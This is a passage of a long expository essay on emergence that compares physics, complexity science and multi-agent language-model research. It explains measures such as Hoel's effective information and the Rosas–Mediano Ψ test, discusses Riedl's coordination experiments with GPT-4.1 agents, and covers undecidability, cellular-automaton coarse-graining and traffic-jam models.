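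Finally, physicists do not choose an order parameter for its usefulness. Magnetisation matters because it changes sign when every atom is reversed, and that symmetry helps determine which materials share the same exponents. People who build groups of agents usually care about something else, such as whether the group does its job well. Fan and colleagues propose measuring "collaboration gain", the group's performance divided by the best performance of a single agent with the same computing budget:

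Γ = Φ_group / Φ_single

If a group solves 60% of a set of problems and a single agent with the same budget solves 50%, Γ is 1.2. Fan and colleagues treat values above 1 as a sign that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts. Γ is a sensible way to check whether a group uses its budget better than a single agent would. But the choice of Γ isn't based on any symmetry, so there is no reason to expect it to follow a simple law, or to expect two groups with the same Γ to respond the same way to a change.

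### Simple parts or complex surroundings

Atoms and language-model agents also differ in where the structure of the whole comes from. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell contrast two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behaviour comes from simple parts and rules, as in a magnet or the Game of Life. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in structure from complex surroundings, as a brain does when it learns. Language models fit the second kind because they learn from huge amounts of human writing.

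Order in a magnet has to come from the atoms and their interactions, but order among language-model agents may have come from their training text. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, every population settled on A, because single agents already overwhelmingly preferred it. To attribute order to the agents' interaction, a researcher has to show that the group did something its members were not already disposed to do, as with the reversals of preference in larger groups.

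Gas pressure, the magnet and the traffic jam are all examples of structure from simple parts, at least if we treat a driver simply as someone who brakes when the car in front slows down. The ant trail is mostly one too, although evolution has fitted the ants' rule to their surroundings. The language-model convention combines both kinds. The preference for certain letters, and perhaps the habit of repeating whatever worked, came from training, while the agreement can arise from the agents' interactions.

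Physicists, complexity scientists and agent researchers therefore start from different assumptions:

| | Physics | Complexity science | Agent research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parts** | Simple, nearly identical, with fixed rules | Simple or adaptive, from grid cells to organisms | Often unlike one another, and able to learn or to perceive the whole |
| **Size** | Around 10²² or more, often treated as infinite | Any size, as long as the parts interact | Usually a few to a few thousand |
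| **What counts as novel** | A macro-level law that holds across many differences in the parts | Organisation that a shorter or more predictive description captures | Behaviour that no agent has alone or that no designer specified, or better results than one agent could achieve |
| **Role of the observer** | Chooses what to leave out, then tests whether the remaining variables still predict | Chooses the level of description, which can affect the verdict | Sometimes part of the definition, as in tests of surprise, and sometimes one of the agents |

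## Can emergence be measured?

Researchers need a number as well as a definition to compare two groups of agents, or two versions of one group. Order parameters and statistical complexity measure how ordered or structured a system is, but they don't compare the whole with its parts. McKenzie's review presents two main quantitative theories that do. In neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory, a macro-level description is emergent if causes determine their effects more precisely in it than in the micro-level description. In the theory of Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues, a macro-level quantity is emergent if it predicts something about the future that no single part predicts.

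Both theories use mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a fair coin flip determines whether a lamp is on, the flip and the lamp have 1 bit of mutual information. They have 0 bits if the lamp is unrelated to the flip.

### Effective information

Effective information is the mutual information between a system's starting state and its next state when an experimenter puts the system into each possible state equally often. Because the experimenter picks the starting states, the result depends on how the system responds and not on which states it usually visits. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) compares this procedure with a randomised trial.

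Suppose a warehouse robot can be in one of three aisles or at the charger. From any aisle, it moves at random to one of the three aisles, possibly the same one. At the charger, it stays put. If the experimenter starts it in each of the four places equally often, it is also equally likely to end up in each of them, so the uncertainty about its next position is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing that it started at the charger removes all of this uncertainty. Knowing that it started in an aisle leaves three possibilities, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Three-quarters of the starts are in an aisle, so

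effective information = 2 − ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 0.81 bits

If the three aisles are merged into one macro-level state, the robot is either "in an aisle" or "at the charger", and it stays where it starts. When the experimenter starts it in each macro-level state half the time, the uncertainty about its next state is 1 bit, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. Effective information is therefore 1 bit, higher than before the merger, although the description is less detailed. Hoel calls this increase causal emergence, and here it is 0.19 bits. Other mergers lower effective information. Grouping the third aisle with the charger, and the other two aisles together, leaves only 0.08 bits.

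The increase is possible because effective information is the size of the description, log₂ of the number of states, multiplied by its effectiveness. Effectiveness is 1 if every state always leads to a different next state, and lower if the next state is random or if several states lead to the same one. The four-state description has a size of 2 and an effectiveness of 0.41, while the two-state description has a size of 1 and an effectiveness of 1. Merging states therefore halved the size but more than doubled the effectiveness. With more aisles, effective information at the micro level falls towards zero, while at the macro level it stays at 1 bit.

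Grouping parts into larger units can raise effective information even in a system without randomness. Hoel describes six logic gates that follow fixed rules but often reach the same state from different starting points. Grouping them raises effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits. McKenzie describes a study that applied the measure to protein networks in more than 1,800 species and generally found greater causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones.

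### Does the gain come from the interventions?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2017 that the gain depends on how the experimenter chooses the starting states. The robot starts in an aisle three-quarters of the time in the four-state calculation, but only half the time in the two-state calculation. If the four-state calculation instead gives each aisle a weight of 1/6 and the charger a weight of 1/2, the uncertainty about the next position is 1.79 bits, and knowing the starting position reduces it to an average of ½ × 1.58 = 0.79 bits. The difference is 1 bit, the same as the macro-level figure, so there is no gain. The gain also disappears if the two macro-level states have weights of 3/4 and 1/4, because the macro-level figure then falls to 0.81 bits.

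When the weights match, the macro-level description cannot give more information than the micro-level one, because anyone who knows which aisle the robot is in also knows it is in an aisle. Aaronson therefore calls the gain "a normalization issue" in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*.

Hoel had anticipated part of this objection in the 2016 paper, arguing that the experimenter's interventions reveal a causal structure that already exists, and that natural influences on a system might also give the macro-level states equal weight. Aaronson replied that natural influences could produce many other weightings. In *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel attributed the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory.

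Hoel gave a stronger reply in 2025. If the weights always had to match, someone testing whether a switch controls a light bulb would have to weight "on" and "off" by the atoms involved. Nobody does this, and the experimenter has a good reason to try both positions equally often. The example justifies equal weights at the macro-level, but it does not show that the micro-level lacks information. Hoel's own comparison with communication channels supports this. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry with the best choice of input weights. For the robot, the capacity is 1 bit at both levels, and merging the aisles is a way to reach it with equal weights.

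Another problem, raised by Eberhardt and Lee (2022) in *Causal Emergence*, is that interventions on Hoel's macro-level states can be ambiguous. Suppose the robot goes from aisle 3 to the charger one time in ten, and otherwise to a random aisle. Merging the aisles still raises effective information, from 0.73 to 0.89 bits. But the intervention "put the robot in an aisle" no longer has a definite effect, because the robot's chance of going to the charger next depends on which aisle it is in. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later versions of the theory also require the macro-level states to predict the micro-level ones to a set accuracy.

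### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, concedes that the original theory needed equal weights to detect emergence, and that it wrongly singled out one scale as the only one that mattered. The revision drops the size factor and scores each description on two properties:

- **Determinism** is high if a cause leaves little uncertainty about its effect.
- **Specificity** is high if different causes have different effects.

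Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is their sum minus 1, which equals the old effectiveness. The robot's score is 0.41 with four states, 0.58 after merging two aisles, and 1 after merging all three. Hoel credits each scale with what it adds, so the micro-level contributes 0.41 and the two mergers contribute 0.17 and 0.42. A system in which many scales contribute has high "emergent complexity", which Hoel calculates as the entropy of the gains.

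The revised score is still higher for the macro-level description when the weights match. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, both descriptions of the robot give 0.81 bits. The score divides this by the description's size, which gives 0.41 for the four-state description and 0.81 for the two-state one. The revision therefore survives Aaronson's objection, but it now measures something different. The macro-level description scores higher because it contains fewer distinctions that make no difference to what happens next, even though it contains no more information about what happens next. This is similar to emergence in Shalizi's sense, where a description is emergent because it predicts more per bit remembered.

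The score cannot rise if the micro-level is deterministic and no two states lead to the same next state. Classical molecules in an isolated box meet both conditions, so their pressure would not be emergent. Hoel answers that most causal models in science are far from meeting them, because they leave out part of the world and so contain uncertainty. The magnet, the ant trail, the traffic jam and the language-model convention are probably emergent by this score, because chance disturbs their parts more than the overall pattern.

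Nobody can check this directly for most groups of agents. The calculation requires the probability of every transition between micro-level states, and 24 agents that each choose one of ten letters have 10²⁴ possible combinations of choices, not counting their memories. There are even more ways to group those states, since just ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) describes the set of possible explanations across all scales as astronomically large for any one event. Hoel proposes a shortcut that avoids searching the groupings, but it still needs the full table of transition probabilities.

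### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, object that Hoel's measure needs exact knowledge of the micro-level transitions and may count transitions that the system never makes. Their theory instead works with recorded data and builds on partial information decomposition, a method that Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010 for dividing up the information that several sources give about a target.

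Suppose two switches control a lamp in one of three ways:

| How the lamp works | Bits from switch A alone | Bits from switch B alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On when A is up; B does nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
| On when A is up; B always matches A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| On when exactly one switch is up | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

The last arrangement is the logical operation XOR. Someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about the lamp, because the other switch is equally likely to be up or down. Someone who sees both knows for certain whether the lamp is on. Most real cases mix the three kinds, and the total is

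I(A, B; lamp) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

For emergence, the sources are the present states of the parts, and the target is the system's future. Some macro-level quantities, such as a flock's centre of mass, depend only on the parts. Rosas and colleagues call such a quantity causally emergent if it gives information about the future that no part gives on its own. They prove that a system has a causally emergent quantity exactly when its parts hold synergistic information about their joint future.

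A full decomposition is rarely practical, so they also offer a simpler test:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − [I(part 1 now; V next) + … + I(part n now; V next)]

If Ψ is above zero, V is causally emergent. If it is zero or below, the test is inconclusive.

Suppose ten agents each choose "on" or "off" at every step. Their choices look random, except that the number of agents that are on always stays even or stays odd. Let V be this parity, and suppose it is equally likely to start even or odd. The present parity fully predicts the next one, which gives 1 bit of information. One agent's choice gives no information about the next parity, so the sum over agents is 0, and Ψ = 1 − 0 = +1.

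Now suppose all ten agents make the same choice and never change it. If V is that shared choice, V again predicts itself perfectly, which gives 1 bit. But each agent's choice also predicts V perfectly, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9.

Rosas and colleagues' theory also covers influence from the whole to a part. If the parity of the ten agents' choices determined what agent 1 did next, the whole would predict agent 1's next choice better than any single agent's choice could. They call this downward causation, but it is not the kind that Kim's argument rules out. Anyone who knew all ten choices could make the same prediction, and Rosas and colleagues say their theory concerns predictive power, not whether a property can be explained.

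A positive Ψ does not show that the parts interact. Suppose two agents in separate rooms each toss a coin once and remember the result forever. Whether their results match never changes, and neither result alone reveals whether they match, so Ψ is +1. *Reconciling emergences* contains a theorem that implies the match is causally emergent, so this result is not caused by the simplified test. Ψ also does not show how a pattern arises. The group of ten could keep its parity because nine agents toss coins and the tenth corrects the total. De Wolf and Holvoet would call the tenth agent a controller, but the statistics would be the same if the group kept its parity without one.

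### Why full alignment can fail the test

The ten identical agents are in what physicists call an ordered state, and an order parameter such as magnetisation would be at its maximum. But their shared choice is not emergent by Rosas and colleagues' definition, because you can tell what it is by looking at any one agent.

The result is less clear when alignment is imperfect. Suppose each of the ten agents copies the last majority correctly nine times out of ten. The present majority then predicts the next one better than any single agent does, so the whole adds something. But each agent still provides about half a bit of information about the next majority, and Ψ is about −4.3. The formula subtracts the same redundant information up to n times, once for each part, which makes emergence harder to detect in groups that agree. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026)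 presents a version of Ψ that corrects for this redundancy.

Rosas and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated flock of ten birds, with the flock's centre of mass as V. When the birds strongly avoided one another, they scattered, and the centre was hard to predict. When they did not avoid one another at all, they circled a slowly moving centre that was easy to predict, but the individual birds together gave even more information about it. Ψ was positive only at intermediate levels of avoidance, where flocks kept forming and breaking up.

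They also tested the Game of Life on a 15-by-15 grid, starting with two small moving patterns, such as gliders, on a collision course. The simulation ran for 1,000 steps, and V recorded which kinds of pattern were present. Ψ was 0.58 bits, so the kinds of pattern before the collision gave more information about the kinds left afterwards than the sum of the information from each individual cell.

The language-model convention does not pass this test, whether a researcher records one settled population or pools many. With one population, every term in Ψ is zero. If the pooled populations settled equally often on each of ten letters, V gives 3.3 bits about its next value, but so does each of the 24 agents, so Ψ is 3.3 − 24 × 3.3, or about −76 bits. A cold magnet fails in the same way. The ant trail and the traffic jam probably do too, since one ant on the trail shows which branch the colony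 uses and one stopped car shows roughly where the jam is. Gas pressure, however, can pass. At a fixed temperature it fluctuates slightly, and one molecule reveals almost nothing about it, so over short intervals its current value predicts its next value better than the molecules do, even if they never collide.

Hoel's theory and this one therefore give nearly opposite results on the test cases. Hoel objects to measures that calculate mutual information from recorded data because causation should not depend on which states a system happened to visit. In the settled population, for example, the agents might respond strongly to one another if disturbed, but a recording in which nothing changes can't show this.

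### Ten agents guessing a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the ten numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or the others' guesses. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

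Making guesses add up to a target is hard for agents that all think alike. If ten agents have to reach 104, ten guesses of 10 are too low and ten guesses of 11 are too high, so identical agents go back and forth forever. To succeed, they have to guess differently, for example with six guessing 10 and four guessing 11.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the agents received only the instructions for the game.
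- **Persona:** each agent also received a short biography, such as that of a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** each agent received a biography and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

The success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions, so any differences in coordination did not show up in overall performance.

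For the Ψ test, V was the group's error, and each agent's state was the difference between its guess and an equal share of the target. Each game had few rounds, so Riedl reduced each quantity to two levels, high and low. Riedl then compared the results with null models, which give the scores expected without the structure being tested. One null model shuffled guesses among the agents within each round, which destroys any lasting roles. Another shuffled blocks of rounds, which disrupts the order of events. A third used simulated agents that halved the range after each answer and did not coordinate.

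The evidence from Ψ is mixed. About 3.5% of the groups scored significantly higher than their own shuffled data at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values of all the groups, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. A combined test can detect a slight tendency shared by many groups, but it will also pick up a slight mismatch between the shuffled data and real games.

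Riedl also subtracted each group's typical shuffled score from its real one. The median difference was between 0.07 and 0.19 bits, depending on which trends Riedl removed first, and it was significantly above zero in all three conditions. But the proof by Rosas and colleagues requires Ψ itself to be above zero, and the difference can be positive even when Ψ is not, because shuffled scores can be negative. The largest difference was 4.9 bits, and Ψ cannot exceed 1 bit when V has only two levels, so that group's typical shuffled score must have been far below zero.

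In a second test, which needed no macro-level quantity, Riedl estimated how much synergistic information each pair of agents' current guesses gave about their next ones, then took the median over all pairs. The median was significant in 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the persona groups and 18% of the theory-of-mind groups, a much stronger result than the first test's.

The third test measured how well three agents together predicted the group's next error. In the plain and persona conditions, they did no better than the null model. In the theory-of-mind condition, they did clearly better (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), but the best pair among the three predicted the error about as well as all three. Riedl concludes that these groups became stable because their agents aligned with the shared feedback, as in mean-field theory, rather than because of complex three-way combinations. Agents in the theory-of-mind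 condition also differed most consistently from one another, which suggests that they had taken on roles. The particular biographies made no detectable difference.

### Did synergy help the groups succeed?

Linking synergy to success is difficult because a game ends when the group wins. Groups that struggle play more rounds and so have more time to develop patterns, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of groups that had finished earlier.

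Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (0.24, p = 0.014). Each made the other about 27% more beneficial on the log-odds scale. This makes sense in the game, where agents have to respond to the same feedback in different ways. A further analysis estimated that the theory-of-mind instruction raised success by about 3 percentage points by increasing synergy, but the result was borderline (p = 0.053). The conditions were randomised, but the levels of synergy and redundancy were not, so the evidence linking them to success is weaker than the evidence for the effects of the instructions.

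The results also varied with the model. Groups running on the small Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in at most 14% of games and mostly swung between too high and too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest success rates of the four additional models, at 60% to 75%. Some tests found evidence of emergence in its groups, but the combined Ψ test did not (p = 0.66), so a group can evidently perform well without passing a particular test.

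### Does a higher score show emergence?

When a team of agents outscores a single agent, developers often describe the team as more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that nobody can compare or meaningfully dispute such claims without a shared criterion. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task, so a higher score alone is not enough.

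Suppose one agent answers 90% of mathematics questions correctly but only 50% of history questions, and another does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. A team that sends every question to the right specialist scores 90%. But the useful information about each answer comes from one agent, so it is unique rather than synergistic. If the budgets were equal, the collaboration gain Γ that Fan and colleagues propose would be above 1, even though the agents don't need to combine what they know.

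The conclusion changes if the program that assigns the questions also counts as part of the team. Its choice of specialist alone gives no information about the answer, but it makes the two agents' answers more informative, so the enlarged team has some synergy. Anyone who claims that a team is emergent therefore has to specify its parts.

Synergy can also occur without any gain over a single agent. In Riedl's game, one agent controlling the whole total could find any number from 0 to 500 within nine guesses by repeatedly halving the range. Splitting the task among ten agents that cannot see one another makes it harder. The groups may need synergy to solve this harder version, but that does not make them better than one agent, and Riedl does not claim that they are.

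Riedl and Rosas show how to test for synergy indirectly by ruling out the alternatives. In the study they use, people answered questions first alone and then with an AI. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. Their ability to work with the AI was also statistically distinct from their ability to work alone. Riedl and Rosas conclude that some of the improvement came from synergy. They also count it as synergy when the AI prompts a person to recall something they already knew. This follows from their definition, since the knowledge affects the answer only through the interaction, but many people would call it a reminder and not an emergent ability.

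Their criterion is useful for claims about teamwork because it separates division of labour from answers that depend on combining several contributions. It works less well as a condition for all emergence in AI. A population may have reached complete agreement on a convention only by interacting, yet the clearest sign of its success is redundancy rather than synergy. Measuring synergy without a null model is also not enough to establish emergence, as the example of the two agents in separate rooms shows. Riedl and Rosas therefore ask researchers to show that the synergy came from interaction and not from shared cues, trends or small samples.

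### Choices that change the result

Even with unlimited data, researchers can disagree about how much synergy there is. With two sources, the data give three equations, one for each source alone and one for both together, but there are four unknown amounts, so researchers have to add a rule to solve for them.

Suppose a lamp is on only when two switches are both up (logical AND). The two switches together give 0.81 bits about the lamp, and each alone gives 0.31. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the individual amounts, here 0.31 bits. Neither switch then gives any unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergistic. Riedl and Rosas also work through a rule that defines synergy as the most information a signal could give about the lamp while giving none about either switch alone. The best such signal is whether the switches differ, because the lamp must be off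 if they do. This rule gives 0.31 bits of synergy for the same lamp. Some of the properties that researchers want from such a rule are incompatible, so no rule can have them all. Ψ avoids this dispute because it uses only mutual information, but it misses emergence in highly redundant groups.

Estimates of information also tend to be too high in small samples, and can be above zero even when there is no information. If two agents each choose between two guesses at random for ten rounds, the pair has four possible states in each round. A standard approximation puts the spurious information between one round's state and the next at about 0.65 bits, several times the median differences in Riedl's Ψ test. Subtracting the estimate from shuffled data removes much of this bias, but the result then depends on how one shuffles the data and which trends one removes.

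In one check, Riedl used three levels for each guess instead of two. With steady trends over time removed, the pairwise test found synergy in the plain and persona conditions but not in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.99). With the behaviour of the simulated agents that did not coordinate removed, it found synergy only in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the second version because it excludes patterns that independent agents would also produce. That is a sensible reason, but the two versions support opposite conclusions about which groups had synergy.

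Larger groups have too many combinations for a full decomposition, which Riedl and Rosas consider intractable for six or more sources. Testing only pairs is practical but can miss the clearest cases. In the group of ten agents that preserve their parity, knowing the states of any two agents doesn't help predict the future, so the pairwise test would find no synergy.

Ψ can detect that group, but only if the researcher chooses the right macro-level quantity, V. With parity as V, Ψ is 1 bit. If V is whether most agents are on, Ψ is only about 0.003 bits, even though the agents behave the same way. Riedl and Rosas note that a program can learn a suitable V from the data by searching for one with a high Ψ. Searching many quantities may also turn up chance patterns, so the learned V needs testing on new data.

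In the guessing game, the group's error was a natural quantity to choose because the agents had a common goal. Drivers in a jam have no common goal that makes one quantity the natural choice. A traffic engineer could choose the jam's length, its position or the cars' average speed, and each might give a different value of Ψ for the same road.

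## Can emergent behaviour be predicted?

A traffic engineer might want to predict every detail of a jam, such as where each car will be at half past five, or only a macro-level quantity, such as the average speed. The engineer might also want to predict whether a new kind of pattern will appear, such as the first jam on a bypass that has always flowed freely.

These predictions can differ greatly in difficulty. *Prediction* (2010) describes how each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office follows a chaotic path that nobody could predict beyond a few collisions, yet the air pressure is easy to predict. Failure to predict the details is therefore little evidence that the macro-level is unpredictable. Some macro-level questions are difficult for reasons related to the limits of computation.

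### Questions that no program can always answer

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The classic example is whether a given program will ever stop, known as the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always answer this correctly. Someone could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, stopping only if H predicts that P will run forever. H would be wrong about P, so H cannot exist.

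Conway's Game of Life can carry out any computation, as Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues note in *More Really is Different* (2008). Any program can therefore be translated into a starting pattern whose activity dies down if and only if the program stops. A method that could tell, for every pattern, whether its activity ever dies down would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

We can still answer the question for some particular patterns, such as a glider. We can also answer questions about a fixed step, because running a pattern for a million steps always reveals its state at step one million, though there may be no faster way to find out. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls systems without a faster way computationally irreducible, which is close to Bedau's criterion of derivability only by simulation. Undecidability is a more serious obstacle because even a simulation may not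 settle the question. A pattern that is still active after a million steps might die down later.

Gu and colleagues extended this result to the Ising model. They considered an infinite square lattice in its lowest-energy state, with a repeating pattern of interactions, and made it compute as follows:

1. They chose the interactions within a small block of atoms so that its lowest-energy arrangement carries out a logical operation. Atoms along one side are the input, and atoms along the opposite side are the output.
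2. They joined the blocks so that each row computes the next step of a cellular automaton from the row above. Moving down the lattice then corresponds to moving forward in time.
3. A magnetic field along the top edge sets the automaton's starting state.
4. They added large "magnifier" blocks, whose atoms all point one way if a cell is alive and the other way if it is dead. These blocks almost entirely determine the lattice's magnetisation.

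The magnetisation therefore reflects the proportion of cells that are alive, averaged over all time. That proportion can depend on what the encoded program does, for example if its result sets off endless growth. So no program can calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice. Gu and colleagues prove the same for several other macro-level quantities, including how strongly atoms a given distance apart tend to align. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) describes a related 2015 result about whether an infinitely large quantum magnet can absorb arbitrarily small amounts of energy.

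Gu and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce a macro-level law for such quantities from the interactions between atoms. But their proof covers a large family of specially designed lattices, many of which may be easy to solve. They also suggest that physicists may have found no exact solution to the three-dimensional Ising model because none exists. Even then, a quantity can be computable without an exact formula, and physicists know the model's critical temperature accurately.

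Whether the magnetisation is strongly emergent depends on what kind of reasoner one imagines. The interactions and the field determine the magnetisation, but no finite method can find it in every case. A reasoner who could survey infinitely many rows at once could find it.

### Why finite groups are different

Every real group of agents is finite. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, points out that a finite deterministic system must eventually return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. A Game of Life grid of 15 by 15 cells has 2²²⁵ possible states, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. Running the grid until a state recurs shows whether its activity ever dies down, so the question is decidable. For larger systems, though, the search could take more time and memory than anyone has.

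Gu and colleagues accept that finite systems are generally computable, but reply that physicists understand real magnets through concepts, such as phase transitions, that strictly apply only to infinite ones. That is true, but those concepts are useful because large magnets approach the infinite case in a known way. For the lattices in the proof, there is no general way to calculate how large a finite lattice must be before its magnetisation is close to the infinite value. If there were, a program could estimate the infinite value from a lattice of that size, which the proof rules out. The infinite result is therefore a poor guide to any particular finite lattice.

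Palessandro writes mainly about predicting new kinds of pattern. The biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that evolution creates functions and niches that nobody could have listed beforehand. Palessandro distinguishes here between being unable to list all the variables that could matter and having the full list but being unable to tell which of them ever will.

Palessandro describes a system in which the second problem occurs without the first. It has one visible register and an infinite row of hidden ones, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, a control process either copies one hidden register into the visible one or sets the visible one to 0. To predict the visible register for the next few steps, an observer needs to know only the hidden registers that the process will copy in that time. If the process works through the row in order, the observer can tell when each hidden register will matter.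 But if the process carries out a universal computation, deciding whether a particular register will ever matter is equivalent to deciding whether a particular program ever stops. The observer therefore has no general method for identifying which variables to watch, even with a complete list of them.

This problem also disappears in finite systems, but a practical version remains. Someone who records only how many robots are in each aisle could predict crowding well and still miss when the robots start handing loads to one another.

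### Is some emergence impossible to simulate?

Boschetti and Gray, in *A Turing test for emergence*, connect emergence with computability in a different way. They distinguish three levels:

- **Pattern formation** produces patterns that matter only to an observer, such as gliders.
- **Intrinsic emergence** produces something the system itself uses, such as a market price that traders respond to.
- **Causal emergence** produces something that people can control without dealing with its parts. To get a friend to play music, we ask, and we do not need to know anything about the friend's cells. This is unrelated to Hoel's measure of the same name.

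Boschetti and Gray argue that a computer cannot produce causal emergence. Running a program is like proving a theorem, because the rules and the input already imply everything in the output, so a program cannot generate a new causal law. If such laws do arise in nature, they must come from processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Boschetti and Gray call this a conjecture and do not think anyone can prove it. They instead describe a test, modelled on Turing's, in which a person interacts with a process and judges whether it shows causal emergence.

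The argument's weak point is the step from "implicit in the rules" to "not new". Boschetti and Gray define causal power as control, and something can be implicit in a program and still give people a way to control the program. In a traffic simulation, removing some cars can end a jam without changing the driving rule. Boschetti and Gray also treat the slow progress of conversational programs as support for the conjecture, but language models have since made that evidence outdated. People control a language-model agent by asking it to do something, without dealing with the billions of numbers inside it, which looks like causal emergence in a computer by Boschetti and Gray's own definition.

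They could reply that such an agent interacts with people, and they suggest that interacting machines might exceed the limits of ordinary computation. But an ordinary program can reproduce the whole exchange, because the model gives the same replies if someone stores the requests and random draws and runs it again.

### Predicting more by asking for less

Even a system that can carry out any computation may be predictable at a coarser level. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, which gives 2⁸ rules. Wolfram suspected that most of the rules with complex behaviour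 were computationally irreducible.

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a rule that would update the coarse cells correctly. Running the original rule for N steps and then simplifying must give exactly the same row as simplifying first and then running the coarse rule for one step. If two rows look the same when simplified, but their simplified versions differ N steps later, that way of simplifying fails.

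Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 65,534 ways to colour the 16 possible blocks of four cells black or white without making every block the same colour. In a second search, which allowed more than two colours, they merged two kinds of block and then made whatever further mergers consistency required.

They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes of behaviour. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. The best example of a success is rule 146, which produces apparently random patterns. If each block of three cells becomes one coarse cell, which is black only when all three are black, the coarse row follows rule 128. Under that rule, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so a black stretch loses one coarse cell from each end at every step. A stretch of nine coarse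 cells shrinks to seven, five, three and one, and is gone after five coarse steps, or 15 original ones. Anyone can predict this without running rule 146, though the prediction covers only solid blocks of black.

The total of 240 overstates how much became predictable. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. It can be coarse-grained to rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step, because the sequence white-black-white-black-white can occur only in the starting row. The coarse description therefore predicts only that this sequence will never appear after the starting row, which is correct but hardly useful. Other ways of coarse-graining rule 110 keep much more information, but they discard only details that make no difference in the long run, so the rule's complexity remains. Coarse-graining rule 146 gives a more useful prediction, but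 nobody had proved that rule irreducible.

In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that nearly all cellular automata can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. But finding the right simplification is difficult. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) estimate that testing every possibility for blocks of seven cells would take about 10²⁷ years. Their faster method abandons a partial simplification as soon as it leads to a contradiction. It found 56 new links between elementary rules using blocks of five or six cells, but none using blocks of seven. Whether more exist is an open question.

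Rule 184, one of the rules that can be coarse-grained, is a simple model of traffic. Black cells are cars, and a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted the cars in blocks of two cells and obtained three coarse states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. This useful simplification is also the obvious one, because a traffic engineer would measure density anyway.

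### When does a jam start?

Rule 184 includes jams but not drivers who react too slowly. The physicist Masako Bando and colleagues proposed a model that does, and Komatsu and Sasa, in *A Kink Soliton Characterizing Traffic Congestion*, describe and extend it. Each driver has a preferred speed V(h), which rises with the distance h to the car in front, and adjusts towards it:

acceleration = a × [V(h) − current speed]

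The sensitivity a measures how quickly drivers adjust. If equally spaced cars all drive at V(h) round a circuit, nobody has a reason to speed up or slow down. To find out whether this uniform flow lasts, suppose each car is slightly out of place, by an amount yₙ for car n. For small displacements, the model becomes

yₙ″ = a × [V′(h) × (yₙ₊₁ − yₙ) − yₙ′]

where V′(h) is how steeply the preferred speed rises with distance, and the marks on y stand for rates of change over time. Now suppose the displacements form a long wave around the circuit, with k measuring how quickly the wave changes from one car to the next. When k is small, the wave grows at a rate of approximately

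(V′(h) / a) × (V′(h) − a/2) × k²

The wave grows if V′(h) is greater than a/2 and dies away if V′(h) is smaller. When drivers respond strongly to the gap ahead but adjust slowly, each is still going too fast as the gap closes and has to brake harder than the driver in front.

Komatsu and Sasa, for example, use V(h) = tanh(h − 2) + tanh 2. Its slope, 1/cosh²(h − 2), peaks at 1 when the spacing is 2. If a = 1, the slope exceeds 1/2 when the spacing is within about 0.88 of 2, so uniform flow on a circuit 100 units long is unstable with 35 to 89 cars and stable with fewer or more. If a is above 2, drivers adjust quickly enough to keep uniform flow stable at any density.

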